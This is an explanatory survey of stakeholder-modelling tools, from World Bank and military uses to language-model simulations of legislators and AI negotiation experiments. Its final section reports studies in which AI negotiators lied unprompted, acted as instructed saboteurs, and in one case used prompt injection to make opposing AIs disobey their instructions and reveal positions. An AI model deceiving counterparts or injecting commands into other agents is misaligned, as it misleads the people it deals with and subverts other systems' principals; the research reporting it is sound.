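The World Bank piloted the Agent-Based Stakeholder Model in Mongolia, the Philippines and Timor-Leste. According to Nunberg and colleagues, the Bank wanted a tool that its staff could use at several stages of planning their work in a country. The model predicted which coalitions would form around each alternative proposal, so that staff could drop or scale down proposals that were likely to fail.

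Abdollahian also co-wrote this account, and he and his colleagues had described Senturion in nearly the same terms, as a stakeholder model that is technically agent-based. The Bank's interviews therefore probably became scores for position, clout and salience, as in Senturion. If an official says that a mining company "could live with" an audit of its licences but would fight publication of the results, the analyst has to decide whether that is a position of 30 or 50 on a scale of transparency. Two careful analysts could easily disagree.

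Nunberg and colleagues conclude that the model is a powerful addition to the Bank's methods if staff use it thoughtfully. It is hard to establish whether the model changed the outcome of any particular reform, because a reform that passed after staff scaled it down might also have passed in full.

The Bank continued to study politics in its client countries, including Mongolia and the Philippines. *Problem-Driven Political Economy Analysis* (Fritz, Levy and Ort, 2014) collects eight country studies. In Ghana, unclear land rights let many people block large farms, so the analysts recommended that investors supply local farmers and buy their crops instead of acquiring the land. The chapter on electricity in the Dominican Republic includes a matrix of each group's influence and interest, and compares adjusting tariffs with first improving the management of the distribution companies. Such advice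 treats the actors as given, and much of it does not require simulating how they bargain.

Modeling a borrower's politics is awkward for the Bank, though, because its founding articles forbid it to interfere in its members' political affairs. A simulation that shows which version of a reform will pass also shows which ministers oppose the reform and how far each might compromise, and the Bank negotiates its loan conditions with some of those ministers. Bueno de Mesquita remarked that a situation is easier to manipulate when only one side has the model. That applies here, and the borrower is usually the weaker side.

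There is a reasonable case for lenders scoring a borrowing country's politics. When a reform collapses halfway, the country still owes the money, so a warning that parliament won't accept a condition may protect the borrower as much as the lender. Lenders also guess about politics all the time, and written scores can at least be corrected.

The Bank could address this by sharing the results with the government, but those results amount to a ranked list of the people who oppose the government's plans. A finance minister might use the list to decide whom to consult, while a less scrupulous government might use it to silence opponents. The union leaders and journalists who gave frank interviews would have no say in how it was used.

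### Boards, mergers and lawsuits

Bueno de Mesquita told the Carnegie Council that Iran's nuclear ambitions and settling a lawsuit are "exactly the same problem", because in both cases each side can threaten the other. He could therefore sell his model to companies as well as governments.

The best-known corporate case is a board's choice of a chief executive, in which the order of the votes mattered. The account comes from Bruce Bueno de Mesquita's own 2009 book, *The Predictioneer's Game*, and no independent source seems to confirm who the client was or what the board did.

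The story is plausible if the directors' preferences formed a voting cycle. Without one, changing the voting method is more reliable than changing the order of votes, as the shareholders' example from Hoerner and colleagues showed. Anyone with the real directors' rankings could check in a few minutes whether the book's advice could have worked.

NYU Alumni Magazine lists British Aerospace, J.P. Morgan and the accounting firm Arthur Andersen among other clients, and describes the work as analysing likely outcomes and advising clients on how to use those outcomes to their advantage. A magazine profile quoted in *The New Nostradamus* says that British Aerospace was a client during its merger with GEC-Marconi, a British defence electronics business.

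In December 1998 British Aerospace was about to sign a merger with the German company Dasa, according to the Centre for European Reform's *Europe’s defence*. On 19 January 1999 it announced that it would buy Marconi instead. The purchase made British Aerospace the third-largest defence company in the world. In *The end of EADC*, Grant and Ashbourne (1999) thought the deal might have ended a plan for a single European aerospace company.

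A consultant would have reason to claim credit for such a sudden change of partner, and the public record doesn't show whether the model was used to identify Marconi, to help with the price, or only after the board had decided.

The same profile says that Union Carbide hired Bueno de Mesquita's firm to help structure its defence after the 1984 gas leak at its plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. The company settled with the Indian government in 1989 for $470 million. Nobody has published what the model advised or what the two sides would have agreed to without it. If the advice helped Union Carbide get a better settlement, it left less money for the victims, a loss left out of case reports that count a client's gain as a success.

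In his reply to Tetlock, Bueno de Mesquita cites two outside publications as evidence that people applied his models to difficult problems: a 1999 Financial Times report by Dixon and Nicoll on "Project Super Bowl", and Allas and Georgiades's 2001 McKinsey Quarterly article, "New Tools for Negotiators". These citations show that the business press noticed the models, but he does not use them to show that the models changed a deal.

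Innovation Toronto's *Software that models human behaviour can make forecasts, outfox rivals* describes his firm as one of several consultancies running such simulations for law firms, companies and governments. In some corporate negotiations, both sides may therefore have used a model, which should have reduced the advantage of having one.

### Later military tools

The US armed forces continued to fund this kind of work after Senturion. Gabbay's *Integrated Modeling of Themes, Targeting Claims and Networks in Insurgent Rhetoric* describes PORTEND, a program the University of Washington developed between 2013 and 2016 with a grant from the Office of Naval Research. The grant paid $321,750 of a planned $826,000.

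PORTEND takes its inputs from surveys of expert analysts. Like the older programs, it uses each actor's preferences, salience and power, but it adds how open each actor is to influence and a network of who influences whom. It can combine the experts' answers into one composite analyst or run each expert's answers separately, so a client can see whether a forecast depends on one person's opinion.

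Gabbay's team applied the method to Iranian leaders' decisions on the nuclear programme. On six of seven issues, the leaders' positions followed the network's main split, between conservatives and reformers. The remaining issue cut across that split, which suggested that new factions could form if that issue became more important. Gabbay presents this as a possible realignment to watch for, but someone who wanted to divide the conservatives could also use it to choose which issue to raise.

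US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, applied PORTEND to two case studies of its own, again according to the developer.

*Strategic Communications Wargame* (Odum, 2025) describes a more recent exercise from US Central Command, which covers the Middle East. The exercise tested the messages in a plan to deter an adversary. Players chose an audience, such as the adversary's supreme leader, the leaders of its proxy forces or the public in a friendly country. They then chose a theme and a means of delivery, argued that the message would work and estimated its chance of success.

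An opposing player argued the other side and gave a second estimate. Three judges settled the difference between the two estimates, and a die roll added chance. The judges then decided the effect, which could range from very strong to a backfire. A team of analysts had scored each audience's starting position and mapped who influenced whom, and after every turn they measured how far perceptions had moved.

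Odum considers the exercise a demonstration of objective wargaming. It made the players state their assumptions, and the opposing player gave them a reason not to be too optimistic. But the measured shifts came from the judges' opinions and die rolls, so they can't show how a real supreme leader would react to a message. The exercise also doesn't show whether the command changed its plan as a result. It does show that military planners still score actors, map their connections and look for the people worth persuading.

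### What case reports can show

These accounts are good evidence that governments, a development bank and large companies wanted this kind of help. They also show what the advice looks like. Whether or not it would have worked, the plan for the Sunni tribes has a target, an order and a price, and it came from software that its makers presented mainly as a forecasting tool.

The published cases are much weaker evidence that the advice changed anything, partly because someone chose which ones to publish. Abdollahian and colleagues write that their three studies are only a portion of Senturion's record. Suppose a consultancy's advice has no effect, and half of its clients get what they wanted anyway. After 40 projects, it would have 20 successes and could publish an impressive report on the best three.

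The people who choose the test cases often also judge whether the forecasts were right. For the Senturion report, the vendor's executives helped decide which newspaper stories counted as the outcome of each forecast. They may have done so honestly, and they did publish the unclear results and Barghouti's change of mind. But loosely worded forecasts leave a lot of room for judgement, and an outsider might have reached a different verdict on the Sunnis who stayed at home.

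None of the cases includes a comparison with forecasts made without software. Abbas was a former prime minister and a senior figure in the Palestine Liberation Organization, so an analyst might well have named him as Arafat's successor without it.

The published record could also be missing real successes. Bueno de Mesquita's firm kept its current client list confidential, and a company that has just steered a regulator or a rival's board has good reason to keep that private. The most successful cases may therefore be ones that neither the client nor the consultant would be willing to publish.

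## Language models that simulate legislators, parties and interest groups

Language models can now replace some of the expert interviews and hand-written bargaining rules that older tools needed. They can read public records and label what each organisation wants. They can also do persona simulation, in which a prompt describes a politician or party and the model answers or votes in that role. The labelling is already accurate enough to be useful. The simulations predict most votes correctly, but these are largely votes that anyone who knew the parties' positions could have predicted.

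### Reading positions from lobbying reports

US lobbyists must file quarterly reports naming the bills they worked on for each client, but many don't make clear which side the client was on. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Interest Group Positions on Legislation*, collected the reports from 2009 to 2022 and split them into about 1.4 million pairs, each linking a bill to a line of text. They kept the lines containing words such as "endorse", "defeat" or "watch". OpenAI's GPT-4 then labelled each line as supporting, opposing, amending, monitoring or only mentioning the bill. This produced 82,421 positions.

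The unclear cases went to a graph neural network, a program that learns from connections, such as which groups hire the same lobbyists and which legislators those lobbyists used to work for. If two companies usually take the same side and one supports a bill, the program infers that the other probably does too. This added 196,683 positions, about 70% of the total. The finished dataset covers 12,032 groups and 42,475 bills, far more than expert interviews could cover.

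| Labels | Compared with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 391 lines that two of the researchers had labelled identically | 96.9% |
| GPT-4 | 1,182 positions coded by the nonprofit MapLight | 91.0% |
| Graph neural network | Known positions held back from training | 78.5% |

The first figure is inflated because Kim and colleagues left out the lines on which the two human readers disagreed. The network's figure is harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues kept only its most confident inferences, which should be more accurate than 78.5%. But they tested it on groups whose positions were already known, and groups that keep their positions out of the reports may behave differently. The network was worst at recognising opposition, which could lead an adviser to count an opponent as an ally.

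These labels supply only part of what a stakeholder model needs. A "support" label doesn't show whether a carmaker that wants a ten-year delay would accept seven. The dataset also has no scores for salience or clout. An adviser could use the number of reports as a rough measure of salience, but it would partly reflect how much money a group has. Kim and colleagues found that firms near the top of the size range were 19.5 percentage points more likely to lobby than those near the bottom, and more likely to lobby just to monitor a bill. A map drawn early would also have missed many opponents of bills that the president eventually vetoed, because opposition rose sharply only after those bills had passed the floor.

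*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) tests how well language models infer which groups a policy affects, and whether it helps or harms them. It covers 34 types of stakeholder and 153 policies from 2024 or later. GPT-3.5, a much older OpenAI model, scored 0.77 on the direction of the effect, compared with 0.39 for always giving the most common answer. But a set of fixed assumptions about who gains and loses scored 0.72, so most of the improvement didn't require a language model.

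Other researchers are automating model-building. In *The Policy Test Lab*, Buettner and Saremi (2026) describe a tool for the US defence department that searches the academic literature for existing simulations and turns them into working code. They say the traditional method, which begins with stakeholder interviews, can take two years. Their tool lists the stakeholders in a policy question, but it doesn't yet score their positions or predict which coalitions they will form.

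### Predicting roll-call votes

*Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025) simulated 710 members voting on 47 major proposals in 2024, a total of 27,770 votes. For each vote, the prompt gave the member's name, age, gender, birthplace, country, national party and European group. It then gave the speeches that each group's representative had made for or against the proposal, with the names of people and parties removed. The model reasoned in writing, then voted for, voted against or abstained.

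About 77% of the real votes were in favour, so a program that always answered "for" would be right most of the time. Kreutner and colleagues therefore used the weighted F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. For each kind of vote, the score combines the share of the model's predictions that were right with the share of real votes that the model predicted correctly. Meta's open-weight model Llama 3 gave the best result. They compared this result with always answering "for" and with a party-line rule, in which a small program classified a group's speech as positive or not and gave every member of the group the same vote.

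| European group | Llama 3 with personas | Party line guessed from speech | Always "for" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 0.711 | 0.615 | 0.521 |
| Greens | 0.867 | 0.860 | 0.768 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 0.924 | 0.903 | 0.909 |
| Renew (liberals) | 0.900 | 0.892 | 0.901 |
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 0.804 | 0.823 | 0.762 |
| Conservatives and Reformists | 0.592 | 0.536 | 0.283 |
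| Identity and Democracy (far right) | 0.529 | 0.454 | 0.135 |
| All members | 0.793 | 0.762 | 0.666 |

The personas beat the guessed party line by only three points overall. For the liberals, they did no better than always answering "for". They helped most with the groups on the right that often vote against proposals, though the scores for those groups were still the lowest. The model almost never predicted abstentions, which made up about 6% of the real votes.

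*Political Actor Agent* (Li, Gong and Jiang, 2024) describes the best-known American system, which simulates 432 members of the House of Representatives using votes from the Congresses that began in 2021 and 2023. Each member's profile includes biographical details, facts about the district, the bills the member has sponsored and 20 past votes. The model assesses a bill by what the member thinks is right, what the voters want and what the party leaders want. The program simulates the party leaders, the committee chair and other key members first, then adds their simulated votes to the model's input before it simulates everyone else.

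With GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the system was right 91.8% of the time, compared with 86.5% for the best of five older machine-learning methods. The older methods had only a fifth of the votes to learn from. When they had three fifths, the lead shrank to 92.1% against 91.7%. Li and colleagues also removed or changed parts of the system to see what mattered:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
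| Full system | 91.8% |
| No information about the district | 90.9% |
| Names and bill numbers hidden | 90.8% |
| Names swapped between members with different views | 90.1% |
| No past votes | 83.4% |
| No biographical details, including party | 82.9% |
| No leaders voting first | 80.7% |

Giving the model the leaders' votes raised its accuracy by 11 points, while information about the district raised it by less than one. The system therefore seems to get much of its accuracy from working out the party line. That is a reasonable way to predict votes, but it does little to help an adviser find a local concern that might change a member's mind.

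### Votes the models may have seen in training

A language model may predict a vote correctly because it read about that vote during training. Li and colleagues tested for this by hiding and swapping names, and accuracy barely fell. But a profile with a birthplace, committee seats and number of children could identify a member without a name. The researchers also took biographical details from March 2024 versions of Wikipedia pages, so a profile used to predict a 2022 vote might describe what the member did afterwards.

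Kreutner and colleagues had a better safeguard, because Meta says Llama 3's training data ends before the first of the 47 votes, although outsiders can't verify this. A smaller version of the model scored 0.681 when given only a member's name, barely above the 0.666 for always answering "for", so the model wasn't simply recalling how each member voted. It could still have learned from earlier stages of the same laws. For example, Parliament voted on its position on the AI Act in June 2023, nine months before the final vote in the study.

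Most of these studies used models much weaker than the best ones available now. Newer models would probably score higher, but their training data covers more of the votes, which makes a fair test harder. Researchers could avoid this problem by publishing predictions before a vote, as Feder said the CIA did with Bueno de Mesquita's model.

### The party line and the members who break it

Tetlock's objection to hit rates without a baseline applies to these scores too, because legislators usually vote with their party. In a chamber of 400 where 380 members follow the party line, predicting that everyone will follow it is right 95% of the time. But that prediction misses all 20 who don't, and they are the people an adviser most wants to find. Li and colleagues don't compare their system with this baseline or report a separate score for close votes.

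In *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Yang, Han and Baldwin (2025) gave five models a speech by a member of the European Parliament and asked how that member had voted.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Each group's most common vote in the past | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o, the best of the five models | 84.2% |
| Each group's majority position on that particular vote | 88.3% |

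The last rule uses information from the vote itself, so it isn't a true forecast, but an adviser in Brussels can often learn a group's line beforehand by asking its staff. The language model did worse than this rule even though it had the member's own speech. Without the speech, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than chance because the test had equal numbers of votes for and against.

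GPT-4o made some of its mistakes because it misunderstood the speech. One member remarked sarcastically that the European Commission never makes mistakes, and GPT-4o predicted a vote in favour. Other members complained about slow progress before backing a proposal, and the model predicted that they would vote against it. A stronger model might well avoid such errors, but reading a speech correctly is easier than predicting the vote of a member who hasn't spoken.

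In Kreutner and colleagues' study, the European People's Party, the largest group, mostly voted against six of the 47 proposals. The best model predicted this opposition on two of them, abortion rights and nature restoration, but missed it on the other four, which included carbon dioxide limits for new lorries and a reform of driving licences. An adviser would especially want to know about such votes in advance, because the largest group can decide the result by changing sides.

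The simulated groups were almost as divided as the real ones, but the model struggled to identify which centrist members would rebel. It also gave plausible reasons for votes that members never cast, sometimes using facts from the members' lives. A client might trust such an explanation more than a number alone, even when the prediction is wrong.

High accuracy on individual votes doesn't guarantee a correct forecast of the result. *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science* (2025) has a model vote as each of the 15 members of the UN Security Council and also predict whether a resolution passes, which takes nine votes in favour and no veto. If a model were right about each member 95% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all 15 votes right only 46% of the time. Many of those errors wouldn't change the forecast, but a single wrong prediction about a veto could reverse it.

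The baseline can be even harder to beat for bills. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* cites a historical record in which only 14 of 558 US bills became law, so predicting that every bill would fail would have been right 97.5% of the time.

### Replaying the Flemish coalition talks

Predicting a vote on a finished text is simpler than predicting what a group of parties will write. *Digital Pantheon* (Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel, 2026) simulates the talks that followed the 2019 election in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. The real talks produced a coalition of the nationalist N-VA, the Christian democratic CD&V and the liberal Open Vld.

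Language models are usually trained to be agreeable, which makes them bad at playing partisans. To counter this, Van Mulders and colleagues turned each party's manifesto into questions with two answers, one in the party's voice and one that was neutral or took an opposing view. For each party, they trained a separate version of Gemma 3, an open-weight Google model, first to imitate the party's answers and then to prefer them to the alternatives. During the talks, each version could look up passages in its own party's manifesto.

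The N-VA version also acted as mediator and drafted the agreement, because the largest party usually has that role. The parties responded to the drafts over four rounds, and the program repeated the process for 22 policy areas. Van Mulders and colleagues ran the whole simulation three times.

They then used another language model, Qwen3.6, to trace each clause of the final text back to the parties' opening statements and manifestos, and to check it against the real coalition agreement. Their Coalition Influence Score gives a party points for each clause according to how much of the party's original proposal survived.

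| Origin of the clause | Share of all clauses | Points | Wholly or partly in the real agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A party's manifesto, kept intact | 44% | 3 | 53% |
| A party's manifesto, weakened | 14% | 2 | 47% |
| Several manifestos combined | 14% | 1 for each party named | 59% |
| An opening statement, but no manifesto | 7% | 0 | 41% |
| Neither | 22% | 0 | 25% |

A party with ten clauses kept intact (three points each), five weakened (two each) and a part in four combined clauses (one each) would score 44. On average, N-VA got 40.0% of the points, CD&V 31.8% and Open Vld 28.2%, and the parties ranked in that order in all three runs.

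The score counts clauses without weighting them by importance, which the older models call salience. A party could win ten clauses on animal welfare, lose the argument over the budget and still come out ahead. Van Mulders and colleagues also didn't test whether the ranking would change if points were assigned differently.

N-VA's victory isn't very surprising, because it had half of the coalition's seats, its version of the model wrote the drafts, and the mediator received a numerical measure of each party's voting power. Its lead may have been modest because each party could have brought down the coalition by leaving. The three parties had 35, 19 and 16 seats in a parliament of 124, so no two of them had a majority.

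Overall, 45.8% of the simulated clauses appeared at least partly in the real agreement, but only 9.9% appeared in full. The simulated clauses often had the right theme but a made-up detail, such as a target of spending 1.15% of national income on education. Judging the 45.8% requires knowing what share of promises taken at random from the three manifestos also ended up in the agreement, which Van Mulders and colleagues don't report. They also didn't compare their trained versions with ordinary prompting, and nobody checked a sample of Qwen3.6's labels by hand.

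Gemma 3 came out in 2025, so its training data may have included the real agreement. But only a quarter of the clauses that did not come from any manifesto matched, even in part, and more would probably have matched if the model had been reproducing memorized text.

### Invented elections, bills and boards

Researchers can avoid memorised votes by inventing the decisions, but then they have no real result to compare the simulation with. *PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026) simulated elections and a legislature using four open-weight models that were small by current standards.

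Onami and colleagues ran invented elections in which 100 simulated voters chose among seven candidates or parties, saw the results as an opinion poll and voted again. They measured how concentrated the votes were with the effective number of candidates, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared vote shares. If two candidates each get half the votes, the number is 1 / (0.25 + 0.25) = 2. In an election for a single seat, theory predicts a number of about two, because supporters of hopeless candidates switch to one who could win.

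| Model | One seat, before and after the poll | Five seats shared proportionally, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.89 → 2.45 | 2.99 → 2.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.61 → 1.48 | 4.84 → 2.44 |
| Qwen3 14B | 4.22 → 2.27 | 4.40 → 2.20 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 2.59 → 1.80 | 2.95 → 2.15 |

The single-seat results roughly match the theory's predictions, but the prompt had told the voters that a vote for a hopeless candidate might be wasted and had named the likely winner. In the proportional elections, small parties can win seats, so their supporters have much less reason to switch, yet the votes still became more concentrated with every model. The simulated voters may have been following the crowd instead of voting strategically. An adviser who used them to test the effect of publishing a poll could greatly overestimate it.

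Onami and colleagues also simulated real elections in seven countries. The simulation correctly identified the party with the most seats in four of the 28 combinations of model and country. All four models were wrong about the United States, where there were only two parties to choose from.

The simulated legislature considered 100 invented bills for each country. Each member had a party position and, if elected by a district, an estimate of the bill's effect on local industries. Groups that stood to gain or lose from a bill each chose up to 12 members to brief, and could later offer them campaign money. The groups could send false information, and they tended to slant their descriptions of a bill's effects in their own favour. After a debate, 1.5% to 5.2% of members who had declared a position voted differently.

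Members simulated with Qwen3 voted in favour about 90% of the time after a briefing from a group that would gain, and about 30% after one from a group that would lose. Part of that gap could come from how the groups chose whom to brief, since they already knew each member's party position and district interests. A fair comparison would require choosing the recipients at random.

Results also depended heavily on the choice of language model. When a member's district and party wanted different things, members followed the district 6% of the time with Qwen3 and 54% with Gemma 4. Allowing briefings and money raised the share of bills enacted by 11.4 percentage points with Llama 3.1 and lowered it by 5.3 with gpt-oss. An adviser asking whether a particular member was worth lobbying could get opposite answers from two models, and there were no real votes to check them against.

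*LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) applies a similar method to company boards. Simulated directors with different levels of trust in AI decided on 154 machine-written proposals by majority vote. They considered each proposal twice, once labeled as written by a person and once as written by AI. Such an experiment can reveal biases in the language model, which would matter if a company used it to advise its board. It can't show how real directors would vote, because no real board considered the proposals.

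### Predicting how someone would respond

These studies test whether a model can reproduce a vote or an agreement, or whether simulated people behave as theory predicts. An adviser also needs to know how a member would react to a phone call, a new argument or an offer, and none of the studies compares a simulated member's reaction to these with the real member's.

Kreutner and colleagues rewrote the speeches to argue the opposite side and reran the simulated votes. Simulated members of the left-wing, conservative and far-right groups often changed their votes, while those of the centrist groups mostly did not. An adviser might conclude that the groups further from the centre are easier to persuade.

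Kreutner and colleagues instead suggest that Llama 3's votes may be steadier when it simulates centre-left and liberal members because their positions match its own leanings, and easier to change when it simulates members whose positions don't. Without a persona, the model voted much as the centre-left and liberal groups did. With the smaller version of Llama 3, some simulated far-right members even switched from "against" to "for" after most of the speeches were rewritten to be negative. The real members never heard the rewritten speeches, so nobody knows how they would have voted.

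A randomised trial, like the one suggested for the older models, could test this with a campaign group that was already planning to contact legislators. Researchers would record each legislator's simulated response before the group sent its message to a randomly chosen half of them. If the simulation works, the message should have a larger effect on the legislators it marked as persuadable than on the others.

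## Experiments on bargaining and persuasion by AI

Someone who wants to change a decision needs to know how the other side will react to an offer or an argument. Researchers can measure these reactions in controlled experiments where AI negotiators bargain with each other or with people, or where legislators and the public receive AI-written messages. AI negotiators now do about as well as trained people in some bargaining games. The experiments on legislators and boards measure only effects much smaller than a change of vote.

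### Six parties and one project

Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, turned a classroom exercise into a test of whether language models can build a winning coalition. A company that wants to build something like an airport negotiates with a funder, environmentalists and three other parties. They have to settle five issues, each with three to five options, which makes 720 possible deals. Each party has secret scores for the options and a minimum total it will accept. A deal passes if at least five parties, including the company and the funder, reach their minimum, and only 55 deals pass.

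The secret scores cover both position and salience. No expert supplies the other parties' scores here, so each negotiator has to guess them. From the role descriptions alone, GPT-4 guessed 61% of the other parties' preferences correctly, and GPT-3.5 guessed 42%.

The parties took turns for 24 rounds, and then the company made a final offer. Abdelnabi and colleagues also ran versions in which they instructed one party to be selfish or to sabotage the talks. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated the experiment with other models and played each version 20 times. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in agreement.

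| Version | GPT-4 (original) | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone willing to compromise | 81 | 55 | 85 |
| Selfish environmentalists | 57 | 80 | 95 |
| Selfish company | 27 | 45 | 50 |
| Saboteur who picks a victim | 63 | 90 | 85 |
| Saboteur with an assigned victim | 58 | 70 | 85 |

In the original experiment, any selfish or hostile party made agreement less likely. The replication mostly doesn't support this. Agreement even rose when the environmentalists were selfish, although for GPT-4o mini the rise was from 11 games to 16, which could be chance. Only a selfish company reduced agreement with all three models. The company has a veto and makes the final offer, so its selfishness should do the most damage.

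The saboteur was told to isolate one party by pushing for deals that this party would oppose and others might support. The targeted party scored worse in both the original experiment and the replication. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that the tactic worked best when the saboteur wanted much the same things as the company and the funder, whose votes every deal needs. A hostile party may therefore be better at making a deal worse for someone else than at preventing one.

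A high agreement rate is only weak evidence of bargaining skill. Two DeepSeek reasoning models had agreement rates of 90% and 95% in the replication. But Carrasco Pollo and colleagues wrote a simple program in which each party changes one issue at a time until it reaches its own minimum. The program used no language, yet it reached agreement in 63% to 83% of games across four versions and beat GPT-4o mini in all four.

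The ranking of the models also depends on the game. Mistral-Small beat GPT-4o mini by 80% to 55% in the basic game but lost by 0% to 55% in another. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues found errors in the original code. The code lowered the company's minimum by ten points and sometimes counted an earlier offer when the final one was unreadable. Both errors could have inflated the original success rates.

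### Recognising a saboteur and acting on it

In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had the same five parties negotiate 20 times in a row, with a new project each time. A deal needed four of the five votes, and one party secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. Each negotiation had at least one possible deal that suited all four honest parties, but they could pass it without the saboteur only if all four voted for it.

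After each game, the agents scored how much they trusted one another and carried the scores into the next game. By the fifth game in the main setting, honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82.5% of their assessments. Having the scores didn't significantly increase the number of agreements unless the agents also had instructions on how to use them. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in agreement in a second setting, where one of the honest parties was a hard bargainer. The ranges cover three ways of calculating trust.

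| What the agents received | Grok 4.1 Fast | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 45.5 | 36.5 |
| Trust scores only | 35.5–45.0 | 43.0–48.5 |
| Instructions, with every score set to 0.5 | 49.0 | 31.0 |
| Instructions, with random scores | 55.5 | 33.5 |
| Instructions and real trust scores | 58.0–68.5 | 42.5–52.5 |

Grok gained up to 23 points from having both the scores and the instructions. It also did fairly well with random scores, so the instructions may explain part of the gain. The best real scores still beat the random ones by 13 points, which is more than chance would easily explain. In another test, Grok got the instructions along with the trust scores that had failed to help on their own, and agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points.

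The agents' private reasoning helps explain the failures. Some trusted the proposer but held out for better terms. Others voted against the deal because they assumed the saboteur's vote would block it, although the four honest votes would have been enough to pass it. A client with an accurate map of the actors could fail to benefit from it for similar reasons.

In the main setting, GPT-5.4 Mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached agreement about 95% of the time with a saboteur present, even without trust scores, although some of GPT-5.4 Mini's deals left a party below its minimum.

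### Controlling the only offer

Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, tested agenda control. Three AI representatives each tried to get the most points for their own group. One of them chose the one plan that went to a vote. If the plan failed, each group received a fallback payoff.

In 12 games with conflicting interests, GPT-4.1 played all three roles, twice under each voting rule. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, and each of those 15 left one group worse off than no deal would have. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both benefited everyone. Unanimity prevented harm mostly by producing no deal, even though every game included a plan that would have helped all three groups. This fits Alonso and Câmara's conclusion that unanimity protects every voter but may block good proposals.

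Ali then ran simpler games under unanimity with a version of Qwen3. One game had these payoffs:

| Plan | Proposer | Second member | Third member |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| The second member's request | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| The proposer's offer | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| A compromise nobody offered | 57 | 47 | 50 |

The proposer tried to get 77 points, but the second member voted no and the proposer ended up with 41. It could have had 57 by offering a plan that suited everyone. Someone who saw only the vote would blame the second member for blocking a deal, although that member had asked for a better one.

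This kind of mistake was common. In all 60 games of the final experiment, the member who stood to lose asked for a plan that would help everyone, but only six games ended in such a deal. When Ali replayed the same games and showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, 31 did, an increase of 42 percentage points (95% interval 19 to 59). Even so, the extra information only brought Qwen3 up to about the level of a proposer choosing at random, since two of the four plans helped everyone.

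Only the member who controlled the agenda saw the counts, a single column of numbers, but they changed what the other members could vote on. Someone who supplies a chair with analysis could use the same method to favour one group, though this experiment tested only a helpful version with AI players.

### Alliances that nobody can enforce

In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, an AI system that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances and may break them. Cicero combined a language model with a planning program that inferred the other players' intentions from their messages. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* reports that it averaged more than double the human players' score over 40 anonymous online games and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than once. *Human level full press diplomacy*, a summary written on the day of the announcement, adds that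 the games were fast and involved 82 human players. A reputation for breaking promises would be a greater handicap in a parliament, where members know one another's identities. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) provides a test setup in which any language model can play the full game.

In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a simpler conquest game for four players, each with a secret objective. Players negotiate in private, and nothing enforces their promises. Forty students and staff from the researchers' university played 82 games, each against three AI opponents. The researchers then had AI agents play from the same starting positions.

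People won 41.5% of their games, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest agents, won 44.6%. The average win rate for a pool of six models, some of them weak, was 22.0%. People bargained harder than Gemini. They accepted a deal without making a counteroffer 56% of the time, compared with 80% for Gemini. They promised to send troops to help an opponent in about one in 16 deals, compared with about one in two for Gemini.

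O'Neill and colleagues then changed the agents' instructions or options and played 162 starting positions:

| Change | Games won |
|---|---|
| None | 22.2% |
| No negotiation | 12.3% |
| Only one negotiating partner | 16.7% |
| Bargain more aggressively | 30.9% |
| Seek more support from opponents | 30.9% |
| Deceive when necessary | 32.7% |

Negotiation clearly helped. Being free to choose partners probably helped too, but the gap between 22.2% and 16.7% is only nine games, so it could be chance. Deception did no better than open hard bargaining, since the gap between 32.7% and 30.9% is only three games. The agents also lied without being told to. Their private reasoning showed deception in 20% of negotiations for the average agent and 31% for Gemini.

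### Competitions and human opponents

Large competitions usually pit two negotiators against each other, so they test bargaining skill but not coalition-building. The oldest, the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), predates language models. ANAC (2026) lists 196 active agents this year and 25,600 negotiations in a single tournament.

For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues recruited 253 people to write instructions for negotiating agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini. Every agent negotiated with every other, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations over a purchase, a lease and a job. MIT Sloan puts the total at more than 180,000.

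Agents with warmer instructions reached agreement more often but got less from each deal, while agents with more dominant instructions got more. Entrants chose the tone themselves, so these are correlations, and people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways.

The agent that took the most for itself used prompt injection, putting commands into its messages to make opposing AIs disobey their own instructions and reveal their bargaining positions. This tactic manipulates by exploiting a weakness, and it has no close equivalent against a person. The agent's opponents rated it in the bottom 4% for satisfaction afterwards. The best all-round entry had its agent prepare thoroughly and hide its plans. That agent reached a deal in 81% of negotiations and took more for itself than 93% of the other agents did.

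*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) matched GPT-5 against business students who had just finished a negotiation course. The study measured how the two sides split the surplus, which is the value a deal creates beyond what they would get by walking away.

| Negotiation | Sessions analysed | GPT-5's share | Students' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a property | 68 | 60.3% | 39.7% |
| Job offer with several issues | 40 | 46.2% | 53.8% |

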